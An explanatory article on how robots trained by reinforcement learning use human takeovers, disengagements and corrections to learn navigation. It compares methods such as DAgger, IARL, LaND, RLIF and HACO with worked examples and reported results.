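# Human interventions during reinforcement learning for robot navigation

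## How does a robot learn to navigate by trial and error, and where does a person come in?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Engineers use this method to teach wheeled robots, drones and cars to navigate, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) describes as directing a robot to its destination efficiently and without collision. Early in training, the robot steers more or less at random, so a person may stand by to take over before a crash and hand back control afterwards. The person's commands during these takeovers show how the robot should have steered, and researchers have built learning algorithms that use them.

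### From sensors to commands

In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation* (2018), Wang, Zhou and colleagues taught a small quadrotor drone to reach a goal through a field of obstacles. The drone's *policy*, the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does, was a neural network. Ten times a second, it took in a coarse depth image of 45 by 30 points, ultrasonic distances to the left, right and front, the drone's velocity and the direction of the goal. It then output a forward-or-back tilt and a left-or-right tilt, which a conventional controller running 400 times a second turned into motor commands. In simulation, an attempt, or *episode*, ended when the drone arrived, hit something or used up 600 steps (one minute).

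Other robots work in a similar way. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) uses a sidewalk robot that takes images from one forward camera and outputs a change of heading. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) uses a simulated car that receives 240 distance readings, like those of a lidar (a laser range scanner), and controls its steering, throttle and brake. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026), which covers drones and four-legged robots, reduces camera or lidar data to 144 distances to fixed obstacles, in 36 compass directions at four heights, and ignores anything beyond four metres.

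The situation at one moment is the *state*, and the command is the *action*. (Strictly, sensors show only part of the state. Wang and colleagues fed their network the last 2.5 seconds of readings to make up for some of the rest.) The score after each step is the *reward*, and somebody has to write the formula for it. For a drone moving at speed v, of which g is directed at the goal, Wang and colleagues chose

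reward = 5 + 20g − 50v², or zero if that comes out negative.

Flying straight at the goal at 0.2 metres a second earns 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, the maximum. Flying the same course at 0.5 metres a second earns 2.5, because the last term penalises speed. A collision ends the episode and subtracts a further 25. A drone hovering on the spot still earns 5 a step, which may help explain why, in one test, the drone that had learned from this reward alone flew into a dead end and stopped there. Li and colleagues consider it intractable to write by hand a reward that covers overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation with other cars.

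### One update, with numbers

A robot that maximised only its next reward would drive into dead ends, so it learns to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Wang and colleagues set this factor to 0.96, so a reward seventeen steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the discounted sum the robot can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Once the robot has good Q-values, it can navigate by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

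The robot has to estimate them from experience. After each step it compares its old estimate with a target:

target = reward + discount factor × (highest Q-value in the next state)

and moves the estimate part of the way there. Suppose the estimate for "fly straight" in some spot is 90. (The estimates here are invented, and Wang and colleagues used another algorithm, but the reward and discount are theirs.) The drone flies straight at 0.2 metres a second, earns 7, and lands in a state whose best action has an estimate of 100. The target is 7 + 0.96 × 100 = 103. With a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the gap, from 90 to 91.3. Had the drone clipped a wall instead, the reward would have been 7 − 25 = −18 with no future to add, and the estimate would have dropped to 79.2. If no better action is available in that spot, the lower number then enters the targets of the states that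 lead to it, and over many repetitions the warning spreads backwards to where the drone can still turn away.

That update needs a state, an action, a reward and a next state, but it does not matter who chose the action. This kind of learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can use steps generated by an older version of the policy or by a person. The learner stores its steps in a *replay buffer* and samples from it at random, so it can use the same metre of driving in many updates.

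*On-policy* methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. They need fresh data from the current policy, but when a person takes the controls, the resulting drive is partly the person's. Wang and colleagues had to rework their on-policy algorithm for that reason. In off-policy learning, the "highest Q-value" in the target may belong to an action nobody has tried, whose estimate is far too optimistic. A robot that learns only from old recordings can't test the action and correct the estimate. Li and colleagues gave an off-policy method designed to resist this error about 36,000 steps of good human driving and no practice, and the resulting car completed 11 per cent of its test drives.

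### The price of practice

Learning to navigate by trial and error takes a lot of practice. In *DD-PPO* (2019), simulated indoor robots practiced reaching a given point for 2.5 billion steps, and they were still improving after the first billion. At one step per second, that would take 80 years. The simulation took under three days on 64 graphics processors, but a real robot's practice can't be sped up this way. Probably the closest real-world equivalent to this brute-force approach is *Learning to Fly by Crashing* (Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta, 2017), which deliberately flew a drone into objects 11,500 times to collect examples of what to avoid.

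Few robots would survive the collisions involved in learning by trial and error, and with a real car those collisions would be too dangerous. Li and colleagues counted collisions while two standard algorithms learned to drive in their simulator, each over a million steps. One algorithm collided about 2,800 times and the other about 24,000 times, although both received a penalty for every collision.

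Many researchers do all the training in simulation. Xu and colleagues train their policies entirely in a simulator and then run them on real drones and four-legged robots without further learning. For two-legged walking, *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes this as the workflow of nearly all current research, because learning to walk takes tens of millions of steps, which on hardware would mean months of wear, falls and supervised resets. But simulators leave out some real conditions. Wang and colleagues' real drone had noisy depth images and delays of up to 0.4 seconds between seeing and deciding, and it needed more help than the simulated one. Pedestrians are even harder to simulate. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots that learn to move among people, traces real-world failures to human behaviour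 missing from the simulations, and reports that only about half of the surveyed projects had tried their method on a physical robot. The case for learning on the real robot, with a person at hand, is therefore strongest for conditions that simulators reproduce poorly.

### Copying a good driver

One shortcut is to record a competent person driving and train the policy to reproduce the person's action in each recorded state. This method, called *behaviour cloning*, involves no crashes during training, but problems arise afterwards.

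In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a small drone to fly through a forest with one camera by copying a human pilot. The pilot avoided trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The copied policy was slightly worse than the pilot and eventually drifted closer to a tree than the pilot ever had. The trunk filled the view, and the recordings contained no example of the hard turn the drone needed. This gap between the situations in the training data and those the robot's own policy leads it into is called *distribution shift*.

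One error by a copied policy can lead to more. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and mistakes had no consequences, the expected number of mistakes in a run of T steps would be Tε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the worst case is T²ε. With one error per thousand steps and runs of a hundred steps, the worst case is ten mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no consequences. More recordings don't always help. In a kart-racing game, a policy that copied a person's steering fell off the track as often after twenty laps of data as after a few, because the laps were all much alike.

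Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes which states get labelled:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains a first policy on the recording.
2. That policy drives, and the expert states the correct action for each situation it gets into.
3. The learner adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the policy that does best in a final check is the result.

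In the kart game, the policy stopped falling off the track altogether after fifteen rounds of about a thousand images each. This is consistent with the theory, in which extra cost now grows in proportion to T times the most that one wrong action can add to an expert's cost from that point on. That factor is small where an expert can recover within a few steps, but where one wrong turn is fatal, it is so large that the guarantee is of little use.

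In the forest experiments, after three rounds and about a kilometre of training flight, the drone flew about 50 metres between failures in open parkland. In dense woodland it flew 40 metres, compared with 80 for the human pilot. Labelling was awkward because the policy flew the drone while the pilot moved a joystick that had no effect on it, and without feedback the pilot turned too hard. The team added a line on the screen to show where the joystick command would have led, and let the pilot label replays at a third of the real speed. Pure DAgger would also have required the drone to keep flying while its policy steered it into trees, so the team allowed the pilot to step in.

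### The mixed policy

Once the person can step in, two drivers share one machine. Let I be the takeover signal, 1 while the person has control and 0 otherwise. Then

executed action = I × (person's action) + (1 − I) × (robot's action).

Li and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, all use this formula, in different notations. It describes the combination of robot and person, called the *mixed policy*, in which the person decides who acts and usually steps in on seeing something go wrong. DAgger has an optional mixture too, but who acts is chosen at random, which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, consider unrealistic with a real person.

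Suppose that at some corner the robot chooses left, which is correct, 70 per cent of the time and right, into the road, 30 per cent of the time, and that the person always corrects the error. The mixed policy then turns left every time, even though the robot alone would still turn into the road 30 per cent of the time. The data also contain no examples of what happens after a right turn.

Here is an invented ten-step stretch of a sidewalk robot's drive, one second long, with heading changes in degrees (minus is left, plus is right, and the kerb is on the right):

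| Step | Robot proposes | I | Person commands | Robot executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | +5 | 0 | – | +5 |
| 4 | +10 | 1 | −20 | −20 |
| 5 | +10 | 1 | −15 | −15 |
| 6 | −5 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 9 | +15 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The person made two *interventions*, one covering steps 4 to 6 and the other step 9. At each of these steps, the person's command is called the *corrective action* and the robot's proposal the *overridden action*. The two actions are the same at step 6, so the robot's proposal isn't necessarily wrong just because the person is in control.

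The *intervention rate* by steps is 4 ÷ 10, or 40 per cent. If the robot covers 10 centimetres a step and the cautious person only 5, the person drove 20 of the 80 centimetres, and the rate by distance is 25 per cent. The rate also depends on the rule for handing back control. In the simulator used in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), a person took over by moving the steering wheel, and control returned to the car once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds. Under that rule, with the last movements at steps 6 and 9, the same drive would have seven human steps out of ten. Published rates can therefore be compared only when they measure the same thing. Counting by steps, Li and colleagues report that their driver had control for 8,316 of 30,000 training steps, or 28 per cent, and that the share fell as the car improved.

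The table lists the robot's proposed actions and its executed actions in separate columns, and real logs should do the same. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calls for this because a takeover otherwise hides the policy's failure. It also counts a run as assisted if a person rescued the robot partway through, even if the robot then finished alone.

### The channels of guidance

A person can guide a learning robot in several ways, one of which is to take over control. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Goecks, 2020) distinguishes demonstration, intervention and evaluation. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed classification with nine dimensions. For navigation, five channels of guidance cover most cases.

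In a *takeover*, the person drives for a while, and the log records both the person's corrective action and the robot's action that it overrode. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the driver kept their hands on a steering wheel for about 50 minutes and pressed a paddle whenever the simulated car headed toward danger. Takeovers require driving skill and constant attention, even though the person drives only part of the time.

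A *disengagement* is only the fact that a supervisor switched the autonomy off. Kahn and colleagues had a person follow their sidewalk robot with a remote control, stop it when it hit something or strayed into a street or driveway, steer it back and switch the autonomy on again. They recorded 1,926 disengagements over six hours and 17.4 kilometres, about one every nine metres. Collecting this data takes a lot of human work, but companies that test autonomous vehicles with safety drivers already keep such records.

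In a *demonstration*, the person does the whole task, whether or not the robot would have needed help, so much of the recorded data covers easy stretches. The 36,000 steps of expert driving mentioned above took one hour.

In *rating*, a person only judges the robot's behavior. Someone watching a delivery robot in a crowd might press plus when it gives way to a pedestrian and minus when it cuts in too closely. In Arabneydi and colleagues' scheme, the Q-value target includes this rating as a number alongside the ordinary reward. The rater needs no driving skill but has to keep watching.

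*Comparison* requires even less of the person, who watches two recordings, such as two routes past the same queue of people, and picks the better one. This gives one *preference pair*. The person can do this at a desk days later, and Peng and colleagues point out that it works even for tasks a person could not perform, such as setting the torque in each joint of a six-legged robot. However, each choice conveys little information, so a learner needs many.

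The channels differ most in what happens while the robot is moving. A person who only gives feedback can judge a collision only after it happens, and Peng and colleagues consider the risk unbounded when people only judge or wait for the robot to ask. A person who can seize the controls can prevent the crash, but has to be present and alert. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "human bottleneck", since fatigue, slow reactions and wages limit how long the robot can train.

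## What can the robot learn from the mere fact that a person stepped in?

When a person takes over, the log records the commands they gave and the fact that they stepped in at that moment. Several methods learn mainly from the fact that the person stepped in. These methods don't need a formula for good driving, and the person only has to notice trouble, not drive well. However, the cause of a takeover usually lies some steps earlier, and the log doesn't show which step it was. The methods differ mostly in how they assign blame to earlier steps.

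### Distance driven before a takeover

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a two-seat electric car to follow the lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The policy received one camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the forward speed. An episode ended as soon as the safety driver touched the controls, switched off the automation or pressed the emergency stop. The total reward therefore increased with the distance the car travelled before the driver stepped in.

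The takeover carries no penalty, but the car receives no reward after it. With the team's discount factor of 0.9, an endless drive at a steady speed v has a value of v + 0.9v + 0.81v + …, or 10v. The value falls to 8.8v if the safety driver will end the drive after twenty more steps, and to 4.1v if five steps are left. Steering that brings the takeover closer therefore gets a lower Q-value, though the difference is small until the takeover is near.

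The learning algorithm was off-policy. One network estimated Q-values, and another learned to output the command with the highest estimate. To make the car try new actions, the team added random noise to its commands. More noise exposes the car to more situations, but the safety driver has to endure it. The driver can more easily anticipate noise that drifts back to zero quickly. After each takeover, training ran for about 25 seconds while the driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane.

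The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as when other people wanted to use the road and the driver had to stop. The team built an "undo" command for these cases, which discarded the episode and restored the network to its earlier state. So even with this simple signal, a person had to judge which takeovers were about the car's driving.

The car needed a takeover every 22.7 metres when it simply drove straight ahead at constant speed. With a policy that learned from the raw camera image, it went 143.2 metres between takeovers after 35 episodes and 37 minutes. When another network first compressed the image, the car needed 11 episodes, 15 minutes and 195.5 metres of practice to drive the whole road without a takeover. Kendall and colleagues report the best result for each version, on the road where the car had practised, with settings tuned in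 a simulator. Their experiment shows that a real car can learn from takeovers in minutes, but it does not show that the skill carries over to another road.

They also point out that the training signal fades as the car improves, because takeovers become rarer. The reward contains no destination, so a car could raise its score by avoiding difficult turns.

### A price on every intervened step

In Wang and colleagues' drone experiments, the flight continued after a person took over, and the penalty depended on how long the person had to help. Their method, Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning (IARL), makes three changes to a standard on-policy algorithm.

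The first is to the reward. At every step under human control, the algorithm subtracts a fixed penalty b, which the team set to 5:

reward during training = ordinary reward − 5 × I,

where I is the takeover signal. A drone flying at 0.20 metres a second towards the goal earns 7. If a person is flying it, the same movement earns 2, which is less than the 5 that the drone would earn by hovering unaided.

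Discounting carries the penalty back to the steps before the takeover. Suppose the drone flies straight at 0.20 metres a second indefinitely. With the discount factor of 0.96, its return is 7 ÷ 0.04 = 175. Now suppose that a supervisor will take over for ten steps somewhere ahead and keep to the same course and speed. At the first of these steps, the ten penalties together are worth 5 + 0.96 × 5 + …, or 41.9. For every step further back, this cost shrinks by 4 per cent:

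| Steps until the takeover | Discounted cost of the takeover | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.9 | 133.1 |
| 10 | 27.9 | 147.1 |
| 17 | 20.9 | 154.1 |
| 50 | 5.4 | 169.6 |

If the drone could have turned away ten steps before the takeover without any other penalty, its return would have been 27.9 higher than if it had flown on. Over many flights, the algorithm makes such turns more likely, and the drone doesn't have to hit anything to learn them.

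The second change concerns the steps that the person flew. The robot didn't choose the actions at these steps, so the usual on-policy update doesn't fit them. If G is the probability that the supervisor has control in a given state, the mixed policy takes an action with probability

G × (supervisor's probability of it) + (1 − G) × (robot's probability of it).

Only the second term depends on the robot's network. When Wang and colleagues work out the gradient, they get the usual update multiplied by a factor

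K = (1 − G) × (robot's probability) ÷ (mixed policy's probability).

K is 0 where the supervisor always takes over, so the network learns nothing from that step, and 1 where the supervisor never does, which leaves the usual update unchanged. The algorithm doesn't know G, so it estimates K as 1 if the robot had control and 0 if the person did. This estimate can be far off for a single step when the supervisor was about equally likely to take over or not, but the team found the error acceptable. The masked steps still count towards the return, which is how their penalties reach the robot's earlier actions.

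Masking leaves the network untrained in places where the supervisor always has control. The third change therefore adds an imitation loss, which is the squared difference between the network's command and the person's at every intervened step, with a weight of 2. This is behaviour cloning applied only to the corrective actions.

To test the method, the team scattered walls and buckets at random over a simulated area of ten by ten metres. They made 100 such scenes, trained in 90 and tested in the other 10. Each learner had a million frames of experience. After training, the drones flew the test scenes with no supervisor:

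| Method | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning (copying the expert's flights) | 40% |
| DAgger | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for collisions | 22.5% |
| IARL without the imitation loss | 42% |
| IARL with the imitation loss | 0% |

The fourth row gives the most direct evidence of what a bare takeover can teach, because this drone learned from the penalty alone. It did acceptably while the supervisor was on duty, but without the supervisor it crashed as often as the drone that had only copied the expert. It had learned to avoid places where someone would step in, but had never practised getting out of them. Drones trained with DAgger, which received the expert's commands for every state but no penalty, still collided on about one flight in four. In this experiment, the robot needed both the fact of the takeover and the correction.

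The zero crash rate calls for some caution because it is an average over the last five evaluations in ten scenes, or about fifty flights. A drone that crashed on 5 per cent of its flights would still complete fifty flights without a crash about one time in thirteen.

The supervisor was also a program. It planned the shortest clear route on a map that the drone could not see, and a model trained on 50,000 frames of human supervision determined when it should take over. This simulated expert prevented about 95 per cent of the collisions during training. Wang and colleagues dropped the episodes in which the drone still collided, so that it would learn from interventions only. This kept the comparison clean, but on a real drone those episodes would have been crashes. The intervention rate fell below 1 per cent of steps but never quite reached zero, partly because the program sometimes took over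 when the drone could have avoided the obstacle alone.

For the real drone, which weighed 1.6 kilograms, the team took the networks trained in simulation and tuned them on 100,000 frames of a person flying. The drone then practised among foam-board pillars while a human operator watched with a remote control. Every 20,000 frames, the team tested it in two arrangements reserved for testing. The share of steps under human control fell substantially, but not as far as in simulation, partly because the real drone had a delay of 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, during which it would travel six to eight centimetres at the target speed. Because a crash would have been dangerous, the operator stayed ready to take over during the tests too, so there is no collision rate for the real drone on its own.

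### Predicting the disengagement

LaND, the method Kahn and colleagues developed for their sidewalk robot, uses a network that takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands. For each command, the network estimates the probability that the person will have switched the autonomy off by then. The robot steers to keep these probabilities low. The method has no Q-values and no penalty to spread backwards.

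The training data were the 17.4 kilometres of driving with 1,926 disengagements. The robot saved a record every half metre, 34,800 in all, so only about one record in eighteen was a disengagement. A network trained on these records could score well by always predicting no disengagement. The team therefore built each training batch so that half of its sequences ended in a disengagement. When a disengagement came partway through a sequence, they filled the rest with random commands and labelled them all "disengaged", assuming that no later steering could undo the failure.

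On the sidewalk, a planner samples 8,192 candidate command sequences and gives each one a cost:

cost = sum of the predicted disengagement probabilities + α × (squared deviation from the desired heading).

As an invented example, suppose bearing left has predicted probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 for the next three commands, and going straight has 0.05, 0.30 and 0.80. The sums are 0.10 and 1.15, so the robot bears left. It carries out only the first command, then takes a new image and plans again. The second term in the cost lets a user choose a direction at a junction. The test routes had no junctions, so the team set α to zero. The experiments therefore measured how well the robot stayed on the sidewalk and avoided obstacles, not whether it could reach a destination.

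The network takes the steering commands as input, so it can learn from drives made by any policy. The logs came partly from LaND and partly from the methods it was compared with. The person only has to put the robot back on the sidewalk, because LaND doesn't imitate the person's steering.

On 2.3 kilometres of sidewalk that was not in the training data, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements. Behaviour cloning averaged 13.4 metres, and a version of the method from *Learning to Drive in a Day* averaged 2.0. A third of LaND's runs were longer than 50 metres and one was longer than 400, while no run by either of the other methods exceeded 50.

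Kahn and colleagues built both baselines themselves, and the conditions suited neither. The cloning policy copied the logged steering, except within two metres of a disengagement, but much of that steering came from imperfect robot policies rather than a skilled driver. The original code for the other baseline was not available, so the team combined existing software. They also replaced the reward for speed with −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, and trained the policy on the shared logs, whereas the original car had learned from its own practice. The 2.0 metres is therefore weak evidence about the original method. The 87.5 metres does not depend on the baselines, although it is based on only about 26 disengagements.

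In a further test, LaND drove 1.3 kilometres of new sidewalk and averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements. The team added this drive to the training data, trained the network further and sent the robot over the same route again. It averaged 218.3 metres, and disengagements fell from about thirteen to about six. This is useful for a delivery robot that travels the same streets every day, but it doesn't show that the extra data helped anywhere else.

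### Penalising only the onset

IARL penalises a long rescue more than a short one, whereas *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) penalises only the start of a rescue. The only rewards are −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, including those under the person's control. An off-policy algorithm then learns Q-values from all the data. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the return is about −0.90 if a single takeover is ten steps away, −0.37 if it is a hundred steps away, and 0 if there is no takeover.

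They reason that a mistake is often easier to spot than to correct well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision sets a poor example, because the car should have avoided the situation. A learner that copies the driver will learn to slam on the brakes, while one that only tries to avoid takeovers can learn to slow down earlier and may end up driving better than the person.

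The invented ten-step drive of the sidewalk robot, with takeovers at steps 4 to 6 and at step 9, shows how differently the four methods would label the same events. (The distance reward is the one from *Learning to Drive in a Day*, and the IARL penalty comes on top of an ordinary reward.)

| Step | In control | Distance reward | IARL penalty | LaND label | RLIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | robot | 10 cm each | 0 | engaged | 0 |
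| 3 | robot | 10 cm | 0 | engaged | −1 |
| 4 | person | episode ends | −5 | disengaged | 0 |
| 5–6 | person | – | −5 each | – | 0 |
| 7 | robot | 10 cm | 0 | engaged | 0 |
| 8 | robot | 10 cm | 0 | engaged | −1 |
| 9 | person | episode ends | −5 | disengaged | 0 |
| 10 | robot | 10 cm | 0 | engaged | 0 |

At step 8 the robot went straight, which may have been reasonable. The person overrode the sharp right turn it proposed at step 9, but RLIF assigns the −1 reward to step 8. This error matters little if, over many drives, takeovers follow bad actions more often than good ones.

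The theory behind RLIF turns this into a precise assumption. It separates the person's ability to drive from their ability to judge someone else's driving. A reference policy represents the person's judgement, and its Q-values measure how good each action is. If the robot's action is worse than the person's by more than a margin δ, the person steps in with probability β, which must be above one half. Otherwise the person steps in with probability 1 − β. Luo and colleagues also assume that a robot driving like the person, or like the reference policy, would earn the highest possible takeover reward.

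Under these assumptions, they bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Write "best", "judge" and "driver" for the returns of the optimal policy, the reference policy and the person's own driving. Then

shortfall of RLIF ≤ the smaller of (best − judge) and (best − driver), plus δε ÷ (1 − γ)

shortfall of DAgger ≤ (best − driver) + δε ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the share of states in which the learned policy acts differently from the person (for RLIF, from the person or the reference policy, whichever is larger).

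Suppose the best return is 100, the person's own driving earns 60, and their judgement corresponds to a policy that earns 95. With δ = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 10. RLIF then falls short of the best return by at most 5 + 10 = 15, and DAgger by at most 40 + 10 = 50. If the person judges no better than they drive, both limits are 50. So RLIF should beat DAgger, which copies the person's driving, when the person recognises bad driving but can't drive the machine well, as may happen with an awkward remote control. If the person drives very well, RLIF has little room to improve on copying them.

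These are upper limits, so the method with the smaller limit won't necessarily produce a better robot. The comparison also assumes that ε is the same for both methods, although it can be larger for RLIF, and that the learner has already found the best policy for the takeover reward. Finding that policy can take a lot of data.

The only navigation test used a small grid of six by six squares. The learner had to follow a particular route from one corner to the other, learning only from a simulated expert's interventions. After 20 rounds of five drives, its policy matched the best one along the whole route. Luo and colleagues used an exact calculation instead of a neural network, so the test confirms the idea but doesn't show how well a network would learn it.

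Their larger simulations used other tasks, including a two-legged walker. They varied the quality of the driving and the judging separately. The results below are for a poor driver, whose own walking scored about 20 on a scale where 100 is a good expert:

| Method and timing of the takeovers | Score of the learned policy |
|---|---|
| RLIF, excellent judge | 102.9 |
| RLIF, mediocre judge | 66.8 |
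| RLIF, poor judge | 33.6 |
| RLIF, takeovers at random | 19.1 |
| Copying the corrections | 11.9 |

The last row is HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over and the learner copies the corrections. All the learners started with ten expert-quality recorded runs. Cloning those runs alone gave a score of 44, so copying the poor driver's corrections did more harm than good. With an excellent judge deciding when to take over, RLIF learned to walk about five times as well as the person correcting it. With random takeovers, it did no better than that person, as one would expect if the useful information lies in the timing. With a near-perfect driver, RLIF no longer had an advantage over copying, scoring 109.0 compared with 112.7 for one version of HG-DAgger.

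The excellent judge was a value function that compared two actions at every step. A person can't do that without delay or fatigue, so Luo and colleagues also had a human operator supervise a real robot arm. In about 20 minutes, the arm learned to push a peg into a tight hole, succeeding in 20 of 20 trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 19 of 20. They did not test the method on a mobile robot.

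### When people really step in

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that recent research has turned to where interventions come from and how reliable they are. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about timing against real behaviour. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, for 24 training runs in all. Compared with the best available action, the arm's current action was nearly as good at takeovers as at other times. The difference was that, shortly before takeovers, the arm had stopped making progress or gone backwards.

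In held-out test data, a rule based on stalled progress caught 61 per cent of the takeovers, and a rule based on bad actions, like the one in RLIF's theory, caught 45 per cent. Neither rule predicts well when people will take over, because only 17.5 per cent of the progress rule's alarms and 11 per cent of the other rule's coincided with a real takeover.

If people step in because a robot has been dithering, RLIF gives the −1 to the last step of the dithering, which may be no worse than the steps before it. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise several learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task in the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. This is hard to reconcile with RLIF's quick success on the real arm. The tasks were different, and neither study tested navigation, so it is unclear how well RLIF would work with a person supervising a mobile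 robot.

Their own method, Q-OIL, reverses the sign used in IARL by giving a bonus to steps under human control, so that the robot tries the kind of action the person took. If this bonus spread to the failures before the takeover, the robot might learn to get into trouble in order to be helped. Q-OIL prevents this with a second set of Q-values that leaves the bonus out. *GAINS* (2026) addresses the inconsistency of human interventions with a learner that estimates the whole range of returns that may follow an action and chooses between actions by comparing their bad outcomes. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), software that learns alongside a robot arm, rather than a person, makes nearly all the takeovers.

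In *Improving While Deployed*, a study of road driving, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extended the blame from one step to the six seconds before a takeover. They trained a driving network on logs of 11,162 takeovers in three Chinese cities, without any further practice on the road. Copying the seconds before a takeover would teach the car to repeat the mistake and then correct it late, so they trained a second network to score possible paths and to rate the recorded path in those six seconds below the alternatives. The alternatives included variations on the car's own plans and the driver's correction moved up to two and a half seconds earlier. When an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path, as happened in about a third of cases, it became the new training target.

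In 587 difficult traffic scenes reconstructed from real drives, the original network succeeded in 70.9 per cent, a network that imitated the recorded drives in 75.3 per cent, and the new network in 81.6 per cent. To measure what the takeovers themselves contributed, Ren and colleagues also trained the scoring network without marking the six seconds as bad. On a nearly identical set of scenes, success fell from 81.4 to 77.2 per cent. Knowing that a person had stepped in therefore added about four percentage points to what the recorded driving and the alternative paths provided. The other vehicles followed their recorded routes whatever the car did, so the tests can't show how the network would cope with drivers who react to it.

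## What can it learn from the person's corrections when there is no reward?

When a person takes over, the log records both the command the robot proposed and the command the person gave instead. At step 4 of the invented sidewalk drive, the robot proposed turning 10 degrees right and the person turned 20 degrees left. Several methods learn to navigate from such pairs without any reward from the environment. They treat each pair as evidence that the person's action was better in that situation. Most of them store this evidence in a *proxy value*, a Q-value learned from human interventions instead of from a reward.

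### Raising one value and lowering the other

Li and colleagues called the method they developed for their simulated car Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO). Its policy learns to maximise

proxy value + randomness of its actions − expected cost of takeovers.

The proxy value comes from the pairs. At every step under human control, the algorithm adjusts a network to make this difference smaller:

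Q(state, robot's action) − Q(state, person's action).

The value of the corrective action goes up and the value of the overridden action goes down. At step 6 of the sidewalk drive, the robot and the person chose the same action, so the difference is zero and nothing changes.

These comparisons cover only the situations in which someone took over. Everywhere else, HACO relies on the ordinary Q-value update without the reward. Apart from a bonus for randomness, the target for an executed action is the discount factor times the value in the next state. This update carries high values back to the steps that lead to them, but only if the car reaches the high-value states often enough. The objective therefore includes randomness, or *entropy*, to keep the car exploring within the limits the person allows.

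Li and colleagues plotted the learned values for several traffic scenes. The values were low around traffic cones and around a vehicle merging into the car's lane, although nobody had written a penalty for either. Where the car could pass another vehicle on either side, the values were much higher on the right, the side the person preferred.

Takeovers carry a penalty because the proxy value describes the mixed policy of person and robot, not the robot alone. If the person takes over and drives well whenever the car heads for the edge of the road, heading for the edge leads to steps with high values. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the trained car drove straight for the edge and, with nobody to take over, completed none of its test drives.

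HACO applies this cost only at the first step of a takeover, on the assumption that the action proposed at that step triggered the takeover. In the sidewalk drive, it would apply the cost at steps 4 and 9, whereas RLIF penalises steps 3 and 8 and IARL penalises every step under human control. A second network estimates how much of this cost is still to come.

The simplest cost would be 1 for every takeover. But people react late, and by the time they take over, the robot may already be correcting its own mistake. A fixed cost would then punish a good action. HACO instead compares the directions of the two commands:

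cost = 1 − cosine of the angle between the robot's command and the person's.

The cost is 0 if the commands point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose each command consists of two numbers, steering (negative is left) and throttle (negative is braking), and the person steers left and brakes with (−0.6, −0.8). If the robot had proposed driving straight ahead at full throttle, (0, 1), the cosine is −0.8 and the cost is 1.8. If the person reacted late and the robot was already proposing (−0.8, −0.6), the cosine is 0.96 and the cost is 0.04. The measure ignores the strength of the commands, so a robot that proposed a tenth of the necessary steering and braking would have a cost of 0.

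Li and colleagues tested what each choice contributed, with a person supervising every version:

| Version of HACO | Average return in tests | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349 | 83% |
| Person takes over less often, for longer | 220 | 40% |
| Fixed cost of 1 per takeover | 23 | 0% |
| No cost for takeovers | 85 | 0% |

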